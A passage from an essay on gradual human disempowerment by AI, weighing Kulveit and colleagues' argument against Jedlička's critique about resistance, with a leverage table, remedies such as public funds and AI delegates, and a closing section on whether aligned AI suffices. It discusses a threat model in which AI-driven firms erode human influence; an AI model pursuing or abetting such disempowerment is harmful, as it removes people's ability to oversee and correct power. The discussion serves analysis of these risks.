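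Jedlička expects people whose livelihoods depend on the AI industry and people it has displaced to form rival camps. Many of the displaced will be skilled professionals, who may be better at organising than the Luddites were. He also expects the United States, China and the European Union to develop differently because their institutions differ, so people might lose influence in one place and keep it in another.

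He coins the term "social singularity" for the point at which the mere expectation of very advanced AI causes a reaction strong enough to redirect its development. A rumour that a bank will fail can make it fail, because customers rush to take out their money. A prediction that people will lose control could instead help them keep it, if enough people believe the prediction and act.

This is a good criticism, although Kulveit and colleagues don't ignore resistance altogether. They ask why people wouldn't notice the problem and stop it, and answer that the firms that gain from AI will use their growing wealth to influence politics and opinion. They say much less about how people might fight back, beyond suggesting that AI could help governments suppress unrest.

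The timing of resistance may matter as much as its size, because a strike depends on the need for workers, which AI would reduce. As a rough illustration, we can multiply the share of people who object by the share of work that people still do. In one case, only people who have lost their work object. In the other, half of those still working also object, because they foresee losing their work too.

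| Share of work done by machines | Only displaced people object | Half of the others object too |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.09 | 0.50 |
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.38 |
| 90% | 0.09 | 0.10 |

If people object only after they lose their jobs, their leverage peaks when half the work has gone and then falls, even though more of them are objecting. If they object before then, as Jedlička thinks they may, they have the most leverage at the beginning. This calculation leaves out voting, which would still give people leverage for as long as governments respected elections.

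People have begun to object early but have not slowed AI down much, and Jedlička accepts that current protests are too small to stop its spread. Resistance can also fail completely, as it did when Parliament made machine-breaking punishable by death in 1812 and mill owners kept their machines. Jedlička concedes that a failed uprising might strengthen the existing order for decades, and that events could follow the gradual scenario for a long time before unrest broke out. If the unrest turned violent, people would suffer from the violence too.

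His critique therefore makes a smooth slide into powerlessness less likely, but it doesn't show that people would keep their influence.

### Shares, payments and AI delegates

Kulveit and colleagues think nobody yet has a plausible, concrete plan for preventing gradual disempowerment, but there are several partial remedies. One is for people to own part of the machine economy. In the income example, people fell behind because their income grew by only 2% a year. A public fund with a permanent right to 2.5% of all income would pay them 96 in year 20, more than the 89 they would get from all other sources. So people could live very well on a small share of a fast-growing economy.

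They would still have to keep that share. Kulveit and colleagues mention the English landed aristocracy, which began the industrial revolution in a strong position but lost power to entrepreneurs. It is some comfort that many aristocratic families stayed rich for generations, but the law protected their property and society still needed land.

Redistribution through taxes has a similar weakness, and a country that tried it alone could fall behind its rivals, so governments would probably need to agree on a minimum rate. Drago and Laine would rather keep people economically useful, by building AI that makes workers more capable instead of replacing them and by giving ordinary people control of it. This would preserve people's bargaining power, but their usefulness may not last. For some years after computers overtook the best chess players, a person working with a program could beat a program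 playing alone, but eventually the person had little to add.

Another suggestion is to give everyone an AI delegate to represent their interests. A delegate could read a thousand-page bill overnight, explain how it would affect a particular family, and negotiate as fast as any company's AI. This would help people who were losing influence because events had become too fast or complicated to follow. It would help much less if they had nothing to bargain with, just as a tenant with an excellent lawyer still has to move out when the lease ends.

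### Would aligned AI be enough?

Suppose developers could make every AI do exactly what its owner wanted. A thousand firms might each ask an AI to cut costs, and each AI might correctly recommend replacing the staff. Every owner would get what they had asked for, but together they would have taken away the incomes of most of their customers. A firm that kept its workers could not prevent this and might go bankrupt. Kulveit and colleagues conclude that aligning AI systems with their designers' intentions is not enough to prevent such outcomes.

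That is true of obedient systems, but an AI that cared about people in general would be more useful. It could warn a government that its policies would leave citizens unable to resist it, and it could help rival countries reach an agreement they would all keep. It could also refuse to attack a parliament, as the KGB unit did, and so preserve a check on rulers that would otherwise disappear along with human soldiers.

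Buyers of AI systems will influence which kinds developers build. A ruler planning a coup would want weapons that never refused an order. A law could require every military and police AI system to refuse plainly illegal orders, and a legislature is more likely to pass it while the government still depends on human soldiers.
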